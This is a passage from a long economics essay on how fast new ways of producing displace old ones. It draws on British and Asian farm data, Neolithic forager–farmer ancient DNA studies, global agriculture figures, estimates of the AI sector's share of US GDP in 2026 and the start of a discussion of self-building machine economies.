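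non-farm output / farm output = *q* × (non-farm workers / farm workers).

The American figures for 1800 give a *q* of 3.3. If *q* stays constant and the ratio of workers rises by 2.4% a year, the average American rate from 1800 to 2000, the output date comes about 51 years before the employment date. With a *q* of 2, the gap would be 29 years.

In Britain, Crafts's figures imply that *q* fell from 2.2 in 1700 to 1.6 in 1760 and 1.1 in 1861, by which time both farm shares were just under 20%. But the value for 1760 depends on the disputed employment share. Crafts has agriculture producing 37% of output in that year. If it also employed 37% of workers, as the newer estimates suggest, the productivity gap disappears. (The newer research also revised the output share, so this only shows how sensitive the gap is.)

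In poor countries today the gap is large, but some of it arises because statisticians count workers without adjusting for their hours or schooling. Gollin, Lagakos and Waugh found in 2014 that output per worker in the average country was about three and a half times as high outside farming as in it. After they corrected for the longer hours and additional schooling of workers outside farming, the gap was still roughly twofold. It also remained when they checked it against household surveys, which can pick up farm output that national accounts miss.

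The uncorrected gap is the right one for dating a takeover, because it links the two published shares. The corrected gap is better for estimating how much output a country gains when workers leave farming. Suppose half the workforce farms, and the gap is 3.5 before correction and 2 after. With the uncorrected gap, moving a tenth of all workers out of farming appears to raise output by 11%. The corrected gap gives a gain of only about 4%, assuming the movers keep their old hours and schooling. Kohsaka's estimates of the gains from moving workers use uncorrected productivity, so they are probably too high.

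### Working back to the growth gap

The share formula also works in reverse. Two shares and the number of years between them are enough to calculate how much faster the new sector grew. In Britain, farming's share of output fell from 37% in 1760 to 18% in 1861. The ratio of non-farm to farm output therefore rose from 1.70 to 4.56, which means non-farm output grew about 1.0 percentage point a year faster than farm output.

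For Japan, Kohsaka gives farm employment shares of 42% in 1953 and 5% in 2010. Compounding the growth rates for each period shows that output per worker rose about 7.9-fold in farming and 8.2-fold in the whole economy, so the output gap is close to the employment gap. The exact output gap depends on how productive farms were at the start, so the range below assumes that a farm worker in 1953 produced 40% to 100% as much as the average worker.

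| | Britain, 1760–1861 | Japan, 1953–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in non-farm workers per farm worker | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Yearly rise in non-farm output relative to farm output | 1.0% | 4.2–4.8% |
| Coexistence period at that output pace | about 450 years | about 95–110 years |

Using 37% instead of 48% for British farm employment around 1760 lowers the first figure from 1.4% to 0.9%. The gap also changed over time. By Crafts's figures, farming's share of output was 37% in both 1700 and 1760, so there was no gap over those sixty years.

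Even South Korea's shift out of farming was slow compared with the fast sectors in earlier examples. Farming's share of employment fell from about 65% in 1960 to about 5% sixty years later, so the ratio of non-farm to farm workers rose about 6% a year. At that rate, the non-farm share of employment would take about 75 years to go from 10% to 90%. In the earlier examples, a sector that doubled every year went from 10% to 90% of output in under seven years.

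### When the new sector doesn't wait for people

The pace is slow partly because people rarely change occupation mid-life. Suppose people work for 40 years, farm workers are spread evenly across those ages, and nobody new takes up farming. Retirement alone would halve the number of farmers in 20 years. If the total workforce also grows 2.5% a year, roughly South Korea's pace at the time, the farm share halves in about 13 years. South Korea's farm share halved in 12, about as fast as retirement would allow with no new farmers.

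A sector that runs on machines can increase its output without anyone leaving the old sector, so the Asian record doesn't set a maximum speed for it. But the record also doesn't show that such a sector would grow fast. British cotton had new technology, falling prices and plenty of workers, and still grew only 7% a year.

The historical speeds are more useful for judging what happens to people in the old sector. Suppose a new sector goes from 10% to 90% of output in seven years, and the workforce grows 1% a year. Even if nobody new enters the old occupations, retirement reduces their share of employment by only about 23% in that time. Any faster fall would require more people to leave their jobs mid-career, voluntarily or not, than the shift out of farming required even in South Korea.

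## Estimating how long the old way of producing survives

An estimate of how long an old way of producing survives has to specify which of four events counts as its end. Its share of output or employment can fall, its total output can fall, the last people who practise it can stop, or newcomers can displace those people, whether or not their methods survive. These events can be centuries apart, and some may never happen. South Korea, for example, still has farmers, although only about one worker in twenty there farms.

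### Losing share while growing

Suppose an old and a new sector each produce 100 at the start. The old one grows 1% a year and the new one 3%.

| Year | Old sector's output | Old sector's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 164 | 27% |
| 100 | 270 | 12% |
| 150 | 445 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 732 | 1.9% |

The old sector's share of the economy is close to zero by year 200, but the sector produces more than seven times as much as it did at the start. Its output falls only if the new sector takes something the old one needs, such as workers, land or customers.

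The number of people in the old sector rises as long as the total workforce grows faster than the sector's share of employment falls. If farming's share falls 2% a year, the number of farmers grows about 1% a year when the workforce grows 3%, but shrinks when the workforce grows only 1%.

The date when the last practitioner stops is the hardest to estimate. If ten million people practise a trade and their number halves every 20 years, 1,000 are left after about 266 years. But a small market that only they can serve could stop the decline at any point before then. The date therefore depends much more on such markets than on the growth rates of the two sectors.

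### A kilometre a year

Farming took thousands of years to replace foraging in Europe. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) compared the radiocarbon dates of 735 early farming sites with their distance from the Near East. It found that farming advanced by an average of 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year and took more than 3,000 years to reach north-west Europe.

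They explain this speed with a "wave of advance". Farmers have many children where land is plentiful, and some of those children settle a little further out, where they raise large families of their own. The frontier then moves at

speed = √(*a* × *m* / *T*) / (1 + *a* × *T* / 2),

where *a* is the yearly growth of a frontier population, *m* is the average squared distance people move in a generation, and *T* is the length of a generation. The term below the line allows for the years children spend with their parents before they can move. Anthropological studies suggest growth of 2.9% to 3.5% a year, an *m* of 900 to 2,200 square kilometres and generations of 29 to 35 years. These values give 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year, close to the speed of the actual spread.

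The match shows that migration could have spread farming at this pace, but not how many foragers took up farming. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated both processes in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* and found that realistic amounts of learning hardly changed how fast farming spread. They used the ancestry of 618 early European farmers to separate the effects of migration and learning. The simulation that best fit this ancestry had fewer than 0.1% of farmers converting a forager each year, and almost no marriages between the groups. So in most of Europe, foraging probably gave way mainly because farmers' descendants outnumbered foragers.

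Farming took three thousand years to cross a continent, but foragers in any one place could have had much less time to adjust. At a kilometre a year, the farming frontier crosses a valley 30 kilometres wide in a single generation.

### Two peoples and one burial cave

In some places foragers lasted far longer. Bollongino, Nehlich and colleagues studied the remains of 29 people from the Blätterhöhle, a burial cave at Hagen in western Germany (*2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe*, 2013). Some had lived between about 9200 and 8300 BC, before farming, and others between about 4000 and 2900 BC, long after farmers reached central Europe around 5500 BC.

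Chemical traces in bone give a rough record of what a person ate. Nitrogen-15, for example, builds up at each step of a food chain, so people who eat a lot of fish tend to have more of it. Among the later burials, thirteen people had mostly eaten grazing animals, probably livestock, and nine had eaten a lot of freshwater fish.

The two groups also differed in their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. All nine fish eaters had lineages typical of Europe's earlier foragers, while the farmers had a mix of forager and farmer lineages. Bollongino and colleagues concluded that foragers and farmers had lived near each other for more than 2,000 years after farming arrived, with a clear cultural boundary between them.

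The fish eaters' radiocarbon dates run from about 3920 to 3450 BC, roughly 1,600 to 2,050 years after the first farmers. Eating freshwater fish can make bones look older than they are, so these people may have lived later still. However, the cave has no dated burials from the four thousand years before 4000 BC, so it doesn't show that the two groups lived side by side throughout. Computer simulations did not rule out that the fish eaters descended from the cave's earlier foragers, but did not show it either. Bollongino and colleagues said it was unclear whether their conclusion held elsewhere in Europe.

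Two thousand years is not a coexistence period as the share formula defines it, because farming could have passed 90% of output early on and foragers could still have lasted another two thousand years. LaPolice and colleagues assume that farmers lived twenty times as densely as foragers. At that ratio, foragers who still held half the land would have been only about 5% of the population.

### From first crops to dependence on farming

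People can also farm for a long time before they live mainly on what they grow. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, studied the genomes of 112 people who lived between 8500 and 1700 BC in and around the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. People there were farming by about 4200 BC but still got most of their food from hunting, gathering and fishing. An economy based mainly on farming emerged only around 3000 BC, about 1,200 years later, when the ard, a simple plough, came into use.

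These people kept about half forager ancestry some 3,000 years longer than most of Europe did. All 43 early and middle Neolithic men in the sample had paternal lineages common among foragers, while 50 of the 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Women from farming communities had evidently joined local groups and may have brought farming knowledge with them.

This goes against a pattern that Bollongino and colleagues took from studies of modern foragers, in which farming women rarely join forager groups because they consider it a step down. The groups at the Blätterhöhle were not completely separate either. The genome of one person buried there shows more than 75% forager ancestry, so that person may also have had some farmer ancestry that maternal lineages alone could have missed.

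### When people and methods part ways

Ancient DNA from other regions shows that a way of producing and the people who practise it can have very different fates:

- In the lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine, the population shows continuity over 4,000 years, through the whole transition to the Neolithic, according to *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*. In almost all other parts of Europe, new people brought the change.
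- In central Poland, *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports foragers with no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BC, and repeated mixing over three millennia.
- At Brunn, near Vienna, one of three people buried at a very early farming site had about half forager ancestry. *Interactions between earliest Linearbandkeramik farmers and central European hunter gatherers* concludes that the groups began to have children together within the first few generations.

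Mixing may also have increased the longer the groups lived near each other. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues compared simulations of farming's spread along the Danube route with the genomes of 67 people in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025). In the best-fitting simulation, the rate of mixing in each place rose for about 70 generations after farmers arrived. The uncertainty range is 2 to 136 generations, so the finding that mixing increased is more reliable than the estimate of how long the increase lasted. They also estimated that competition between the groups was limited, which would help explain how foragers could stay nearby.

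The transition was much more abrupt in Denmark. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) found in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* that farming stopped short of the region for about a thousand years. Farmers then arrived around 5,900 years ago, and the population changed almost at once. Only some of the later farmers had ancestry from local foragers, and it made up less than about 10% of their total.

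One man buried at Dragsholm around that time had entirely local forager ancestry but ate a farmer's diet and had a farmer's grave goods. He had given up his ancestors' way of life without being displaced. Few others seem to have done the same or, if more did, few of them left descendants.

About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced most of Denmark's first farmers. Farming continued, and the chemical traces of diet in people's bones hardly changed, though the newcomers opened up more permanent pasture. A sector can therefore survive with much the same production figures while newcomers displace the people in it.

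### Farming in an industrial world

Farming is by far the largest surviving example of an old growth mode. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025) reports that 916 million people worked in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023, or 26.1% of the world's workers. The share was 46% in Africa and 5% in Europe.

Agriculture's share of output is far smaller. It was about 4% of world GDP, or nearly $4 trillion, in 2023, according to Moon (문) in *글로벌 식량·농업의 현황과 추이*, a Korean summary of FAO's 2025 yearbook. The two shares imply that the average worker outside agriculture produces about 8.5 times as much as the average worker in it. Much of this gap exists because most farm workers live in poor countries, where output per worker is low in other sectors too.

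Agriculture's share of GDP has fallen in most regions since 2000, yet the world average has stayed at around 4%. This is possible because countries with large farm sectors now make up more of the world economy. The world share could therefore hold steady or rise even if every country's share fell.

Global farm output rose nearly fourfold between 1961 and 2020, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (2024). Population grew 2.6-fold, so output per person rose 53%. The number of people working on farms worldwide peaked at 1.06 billion in 2003 and fell to 841 million by 2020, according to AgriNews (2024). This count is not directly comparable with FAO's, which includes forestry and fishing. If the number kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would halve about every 51 years, and 100 million people would still be farming in the 2170s.

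Farming is losing workers while its output grows, and the remaining farmers are not close to stopping. But their methods have changed a great deal. Synthetic fertiliser use grew rapidly from the 1960s to the 1980s, and since the 1990s it has grown about as fast as farm output. Farmers also came to rely on protein-rich concentrates to feed pigs, poultry and farmed fish.

USDA Economic Research Service's *Sources of growth in global agricultural output, 1961–2022* divides recent growth into four parts, in percentage points a year:

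| | 1991–2000 | 2001–2010 | 2011–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 1.66 | 1.95 | 0.97 |
| More inputs per acre | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Irrigation | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| More land | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Total output growth | 2.45 | 2.74 | 1.92 |

Productivity here means output relative to all the land, labour, capital and materials that farms use. In the 1960s it grew by less than 0.1% a year. By the 2000s productivity growth accounted for about 70% of output growth, though its share fell to half after 2010. Farming survived in an industrial world largely by becoming more industrial, as English farms did when they began to buy machinery in the nineteenth century.

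This transformation has been uneven. USDA Economic Research Service's *Summary Findings* lists too little research and poor market infrastructure as continuing obstacles in sub-Saharan Africa. The world still has about 600 million farms, with an average of only 1.4 workers each. Agriculture includes both tiny family farms and highly mechanised ones, so the sector's survival is weak evidence that any particular method of farming has survived.

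Some of the work has moved out of farming and into other parts of the food system, such as processing and selling food. According to the FAO, nearly 1.3 billion people, or about two in five workers, had jobs in the food system in 2022. In Africa and Asia, about 70% of these jobs are in agriculture, compared with 32% to 45% in the Americas, Europe and Oceania, where farming employs fewer people.

### Why some old sectors last

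Land that is unsuitable for the new way of producing can protect the old one. The farmers who reached the southern Netherlands around 5500 BC settled on fertile, wind-blown soils, and their methods worked poorly in the wetlands to the north. People there could keep fishing and hunting while adopting a little farming. This protection lasts only until the new methods improve enough to make the land useful.

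An old sector can also survive because the new one doesn't make the same products. Factories supply fertiliser and tractors, but the world still gets nearly all its food from farms. The need for food protects farming much more than it protects farm jobs, because better machinery lets fewer people produce the same amount.

Trade gives the newcomers a reason to leave the old producers in place. Bollongino and colleagues point to modern examples in the Philippines and Africa, where foragers supply neighbouring farmers with protein in exchange for carbohydrates. The trade depends on the farmers still wanting the foragers' protein, so it could end if livestock became an easier source of meat.

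Finally, force or law can protect old producers. Allentoft and colleagues suggest that Denmark's foragers may have kept farmers out for a thousand years partly by armed defence. Rich coastal fishing supported a dense population of foragers, who may have been used to fighting. But the delay could have had other causes, such as a climate that did not yet suit farming so far north. When farmers did arrive, they took over the territory and cleared much of the old forest. Nobody knows exactly how the foragers disappeared, but they left few descendants.

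Laws can also protect old producers. The grain import restrictions that Ricardo opposed protected British farmers from cheaper foreign grain until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Protection ends when the old producers can no longer fight off the newcomers by force, or when the government is unwilling or unable to enforce the law.

### Why these durations may not apply to machines

The durations from prehistory are poor guides to how long people would keep producing beside machines, because machines could multiply and spread much faster than farmers did. With values in the middle of the ranges above, the wave-of-advance formula gives 0.82 kilometres a year for farming, which would need about 3,600 years to spread 3,000 kilometres. For machines with a generation of one year, a population that doubles every year and the same distance moved per generation, the formula gives about 24 kilometres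 a year, or about 120 years to spread as far. Even 120 years may be too long, because the formula assumes that each generation starts close to the last one, and a company can ship equipment across the world in weeks.

Learning was also slow in prehistory. If LaPolice and colleagues are right, very few foragers became farmers by copying their neighbours, and children had to grow up before they could start their own farms. A firm can install the same software at thousands of sites at once, but it may still have to wait for buildings and electricity.

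The famous cases are also unusual. Olalde and colleagues present the Rhine–Meuse wetlands as an exception to the usual pattern, in which the arrival of farmers changed 70% to 100% of local ancestry. Using two thousand years as a typical survival time would therefore give too long an estimate, just as it would to judge how long most firms last from the few that have survived for centuries.

Past cases are probably a better guide to why old producers survive than to how long they survive, but each reason can be weaker against a faster competitor. The wetlands protected foragers for a long time partly because farming methods changed slowly. If a new way of producing improves within years, land or work it has no use for today may be useful to it by the time the old producers have come to depend on keeping that land or work.

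## Measuring the AI sector as it stands

In late 2026, the AI sector turns over between about $130 billion and $840 billion a year, depending on what one counts as part of it. The lower figure is what customers pay the two leading model developers, and the higher is what companies spend building and equipping data centres in the United States.

### Four places to draw the boundary

The narrowest definition of the AI sector includes only companies that develop AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third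 Quarter* cites a person familiar with the figures).

These companies also quote a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Josh You and Lynette Bye calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) that the two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

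Revenue overstates what the developers add to GDP, because they buy so much from other companies. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. That leaves at most about $7 billion of value added, unless one also counts the new models it trained as output.

A second definition of the AI sector covers all AI computing, whoever owns it. It includes the systems that Google and Meta run for their own products, even though no company reports AI revenue from them. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing was $219 billion in 2025, up 142% from 2024.

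More recent figures cover the whole world and measure computing capacity instead of dollars. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than during a surge in 2023 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

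The largest measure of the AI sector is data-centre investment, which Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of American GDP. Spending above the earlier trend rose from almost nothing in mid-2024 to 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, so total investment has roughly doubled relative to GDP in a little over two years, growing about 40% a year. The $840 billion includes data centres that do ordinary computing, and it measures the sector's purchases rather than its output.

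The widest boundary would include the value that AI adds in every firm that uses it, and nobody has a figure for that. Economists look for it in productivity data instead, with mixed results. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in national productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

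CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more sceptical still. Output per hour grew about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a productivity measure that also counts capital, and adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and equipment, grew 0.07%.

### AI as an island

Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP is the most complete attempt to measure the sector as a single economy. They imagine every AI data centre and research lab on one island that trades with the human economy. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports.

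They use the power consumption of American AI data centres and the kinds of chips in them to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply by the rental price of each kind of chip. This gives the $219 billion for 2025. They assume that half of the computing goes to training models and supporting research, and the other half to inference, which means running finished models for users.

Services the island sells to people and firms outside it are exports. Korinek and McKelvey value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the inference computing, to allow for the developers' margins. Training is investment, because a trained model keeps earning money after the year it was made. Electricity and human labour are imports.

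| Item, 2025 | How it counts | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | Mostly exports | +164.4 |
| Training | Investment in models | +109.6 |
| Electricity | Import | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | Import | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | Import | −0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | | **250.7** |

The table omits new chips and buildings because the island imports them from the human economy, so the amount added as investment is subtracted again as imports. Once installed, they raise the island's output in later years.

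The result was $41.9 billion in 2023, $102.5 billion in 2024 and $250.7 billion in 2025, a rise of about 145% each year. The 2025 figure is similar to the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines.

The even split between training and inference is a guess based on anecdotes, but the total does not depend on it very much. If only a quarter of the computing went to training, the same method would give about $273 billion instead of $251 billion. Depreciation is a bigger problem. GDP never subtracts it, but AI chips lose their value within a few years, so much of the $251 billion has to go toward replacing them.

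### The price index behind 2,600% growth

Korinek and McKelvey find that quality-adjusted AI GDP grew 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025. Falling prices account for almost all of the gap between these figures and 145%.

For inference, they sort models into tiers by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Each month they record the lowest price in each tier for a million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and they link the monthly changes into an index. A new top tier enters only in its second month, so an expensive new model doesn't distort the index. By this measure, the price per token falls about 97% a year. But models' answers get about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price falls 94% a year.

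A 94% fall in price means a dollar buys about 16 times as much. Spending on inference also grew 2.4-fold, so quality-adjusted inference output grew almost 39-fold. Training output grew nearly ninefold, because physical computing capacity tripled and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds.

At 2023 prices, this would put American AI GDP in 2025 at $31 trillion, roughly the size of the entire American economy. Nobody would have paid 2023 prices for that much AI, so a sector's share of the economy has to be measured at current prices.

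Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an upper bound for the effect on real US GDP growth. If all of the measured improvement had passed into final goods and services, growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025.

The price of AI services fell by 94% between 2024 and 2025, so the bound depends heavily on which year's prices one uses, and no single figure for real growth means very much. AI services were worth about 0.2% of GDP in 2024, so growth of over 3,700% at that year's prices comes to nearly nine points. At 2025 prices, the same additional services were worth about half a point. Official American statistics average the two methods, which here gives between four and five points.

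The true effect was probably far below the bound. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that nobody knows how closely benchmark scores track economic usefulness. A firm that uses a model to sort its post gains nothing when the model gets better at advanced mathematics, yet the index counts the improvement in full. They also assume that the developers' profit margins stayed about the same, though few of those margins are public. On the other hand, GDP leaves out much of what people gain from free chatbots.

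### What the national accounts record

The $251 billion is not an addition to GDP. If a car maker buys $100 of AI services and sells no more cars, the AI firm's value added rises by $100 and the car maker's falls by the same amount. GDP rises only if the car maker produces more or saves on other purchases, or if the buyer is a final user, such as a household with a chatbot subscription or a customer abroad.

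Most of AI's visible effect on GDP has so far come from investment, and imports offset much of it. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment appeared to add more than a percentage point to annualised growth. After subtracting imported technology, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that it added almost 0.3 points in that quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. On average, that was about a fifth of all growth. These figures cover all computers and software, so AI's contribution was smaller.

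Carpinelli and colleagues also summed the value added of technology industries, which captures the services that existing data centres sell as well as the new investment. This estimate was slightly higher, at 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second.

Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the economy would be without the data-centre boom. Assuming that imports supply 75% of the extra spending, Furman finds that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Including the accompanying stock market boom, which made households richer and more willing to spend, raises the estimate to 0.6%. Higher interest rates offset part of the gain by discouraging other investment, such as housing.

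These percentages describe the level of GDP after more than two years, so they are not directly comparable with the contributions to growth that Carpinelli and colleagues report. Spread over the period, they come to between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points a year, far below the one-point lift that would stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

Furman's estimates leave out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman also warns in *What If?*, a page describing the simulations, that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its equations reflect calmer times. Doubling both estimates would still leave the annual effect below the threshold.

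### Three paths for AI's share of GDP

Furman's figures imply that American GDP is now about $33.6 trillion, so Korinek and McKelvey's $251 billion is about 0.75% of it. The table, which is not a forecast, applies the share formula to that starting point and assumes that the rest of the economy grows 5% a year at current prices.

- **Continued:** AI GDP keeps growing 145% a year.
- **Halved:** it grows 72.5% a year from 2026 onwards.
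- **Slowing:** it grows 145% in 2026, and each year's growth rate is two-thirds of the one before.

| Path | Share in 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | First year above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 1.7% | 8.7% | 34% | 97% | 2031 |
| Halved | 1.2% | 3.2% | 8.3% | 52% | 2035 |
| Slowing | 1.7% | 4.9% | 7.9% | 9.7% | Never |

(The starting share sets AI output in 2025 against GDP in late 2026, which makes it slightly too low. Correcting this would bring the dates forward by only a month or two.)

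Halving the growth rate delays the takeover by about four years, but a steady slowdown prevents it. On the slowing path, AI's share peaks at 9.8% in 2034. Yet the sector is still larger on this path than on the halved-growth path in 2028, and nearly the same size in 2030. For the rest of this decade, then, an observer would learn more from year-to-year changes in the growth rate than from the sector's size.

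You and Bye do a similar calculation for the world. If revenue from leading AI models kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but they point out that otherwise growth must slow down within those six years.

### Which path looks nearest

According to chip data, current growth is closer to the continued path than to the halved one. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that the cost of renting a given amount of computing fell about 23% in 2025. If it fell another 23% while capacity grew 2.6-fold, spending on computing would double in a year. If shortages kept rents flat, spending would grow 160%.

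Rents may well be holding up. Anthropic told investors that computing it buys at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

Revenue grew even faster than chip capacity until the summer and has slowed since. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. From the end of July to the end of October it rose from a reported $65 billion to $81 billion, a pace of about 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's run rate did not rise in October and November, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

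Growth of 2.4-fold a year almost exactly matches the continued path, so 2026 as a whole will probably end up on or above it, but the trend suggests that growth is slowing. Price cuts explain little of the slowing at Anthropic. They cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and without them its revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. A shortage of computing power could explain more, in which case growth might recover as new data centres open. Two flat months at one company are also weak evidence of slowing, especially since these companies have grown in bursts after each improvement in their models.

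Investment sets a firmer limit. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on the AI buildout between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. That share would be larger than the railway boom's, but not much above today's 2.5%.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully used AI data centre earns back its cost in about a year at published rental prices. Suppose each dollar invested earns a dollar in its first year, rents fall 23% a year, and equipment lasts four years. By this rough calculation, investment of 3.63% of GDP would support revenue of about 10% of GDP. This estimate is generous because large customers pay less than published prices. The 10% figure is close to the peak of the slowing path but far below the 34% that the continued path reaches in 2030.

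The continued path would therefore hold only if investment grew far beyond this projection or each dollar of computing earned far more than it does now. Computing could earn that much more if AI systems became good enough to replace expensive human work.

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which makes a big increase in investment harder to finance. The fall suggests that investors are less confident that the most rapid growth will happen, but share prices are a poor measure of the sector's output because they can fall while revenue keeps growing. In Furman's simulation, losing both the data-centre boom and the stock market gains would reduce American growth by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point the year after. This is a mild setback for the economy in the simulation, but it would mean a severe contraction in AI investment.

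The investments already under way could pay off even without the continued path. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), who call the boom a bubble, compare several estimates in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* and find that companies need $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030, about five or six times what they earn now. On the slowing path, AI GDP grows almost sixfold between 2026 and 2030, so revenue would be just about enough if it kept pace.

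On balance, the slowing path seems the most realistic for the years after 2026, though cutting the growth rate by a third every year may be too much. Chip sales have kept up their 2.5-fold pace for more than two years and show no sign yet of slowing.

### Readings that would show AI overtaking

Growth in **value added outside construction** would be the clearest change from today's pattern. Building data centres could raise GDP for years, as a hotel boom does, without the sector ever becoming most of the economy. A takeover would require rapid growth in the value of what data centres sell, or in the output of firms that buy from them. Statisticians could look for industries in which value added rises quickly while hours of work and spending on new buildings do not.

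The AI sector is hard to measure because official statistics spread AI firms across other industries. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) urges statistical agencies to start separate accounts for AI now, before the measurement gap affects policy.

If prices stayed stable while volume rose, that would show that demand was keeping up with supply. Semiconductor prices fell for decades almost as fast as volumes grew, which is why the industry's share of GDP stayed small.

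So far AI looks much like semiconductors in this respect. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Revenue has grown anyway because customers have bought far more AI and moved to better models.

Korinek and McKelvey argue that the price of AI might stop falling, or even rise, once AI can do most kinds of work, because buyers would then compare its price with a person's wage instead of with last year's model. Competition could prevent that. If several companies can do a $50 job for $1 and have spare capacity, they will bid the price down towards $1, and most of the gain will go to their customers.

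Stable prices alone don't show that AI is taking over human work, because a shortage can also keep prices from falling. Carollo and colleagues report that prices of memory chips and some other data-centre supplies have climbed because demand outran production. When volume grows only as fast as factories can expand, steady prices suggest a bottleneck. If volume keeps multiplying for several years and prices still hold, AI is probably taking over work that people used to do.

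**Purchases between AI-run firms** would show that the sector is starting to buy its own output. An AI-run firm here means one in which AI systems make most of the decisions and do most of the work. Today's AI companies still sell mainly to people and to firms that people run. The closest they come to trade within the sector is using their own products, and Stewart mentions that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply.

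Such purchases would need careful counting, because two AI-run firms that sell each other the same $100 service every day would record $73,000 in combined sales a year without producing anything for anyone else. A better measure would be the share of the sector's value added that goes into expanding its own capacity, checked against physical quantities such as chips and electricity. If that share rose while human hours along the supply chain stayed flat, the sector's growth would depend less and less on what people are willing to buy.

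## Projecting a machine economy that builds its own capacity

If machines could do nearly all physical and mental work, an economy could manufacture its own workers along with its factories. That isn't true in late 2026, when people still build the data centres and buy most of what the data centres sell. A few economists and AI researchers have worked out how fast such an economy could grow once machines can do that work.

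"Nearly all" covers less than it seems to. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that machines need to mine, smelt, build and assemble, and that growth hardly depends on whether they can also replace doctors or babysitters. He thinks mental work is harder to automate than physical work. People have done skilled jobs through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so a machine with a competent controller can already do a lot. That history is good evidence that machines can work at a bench or on a factory floor, but weaker evidence that they can do jobs like rewiring an old house.

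### Von Neumann's growth rate

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first published in German in 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that runs entirely on its own products. Each process turns some goods into others, and everything left over goes back into production. He assumed that labour could expand without limit as long as the economy produced the workers' necessities. This assumption is unrealistic for people, who take about twenty years to grow up, but much less so for robots.

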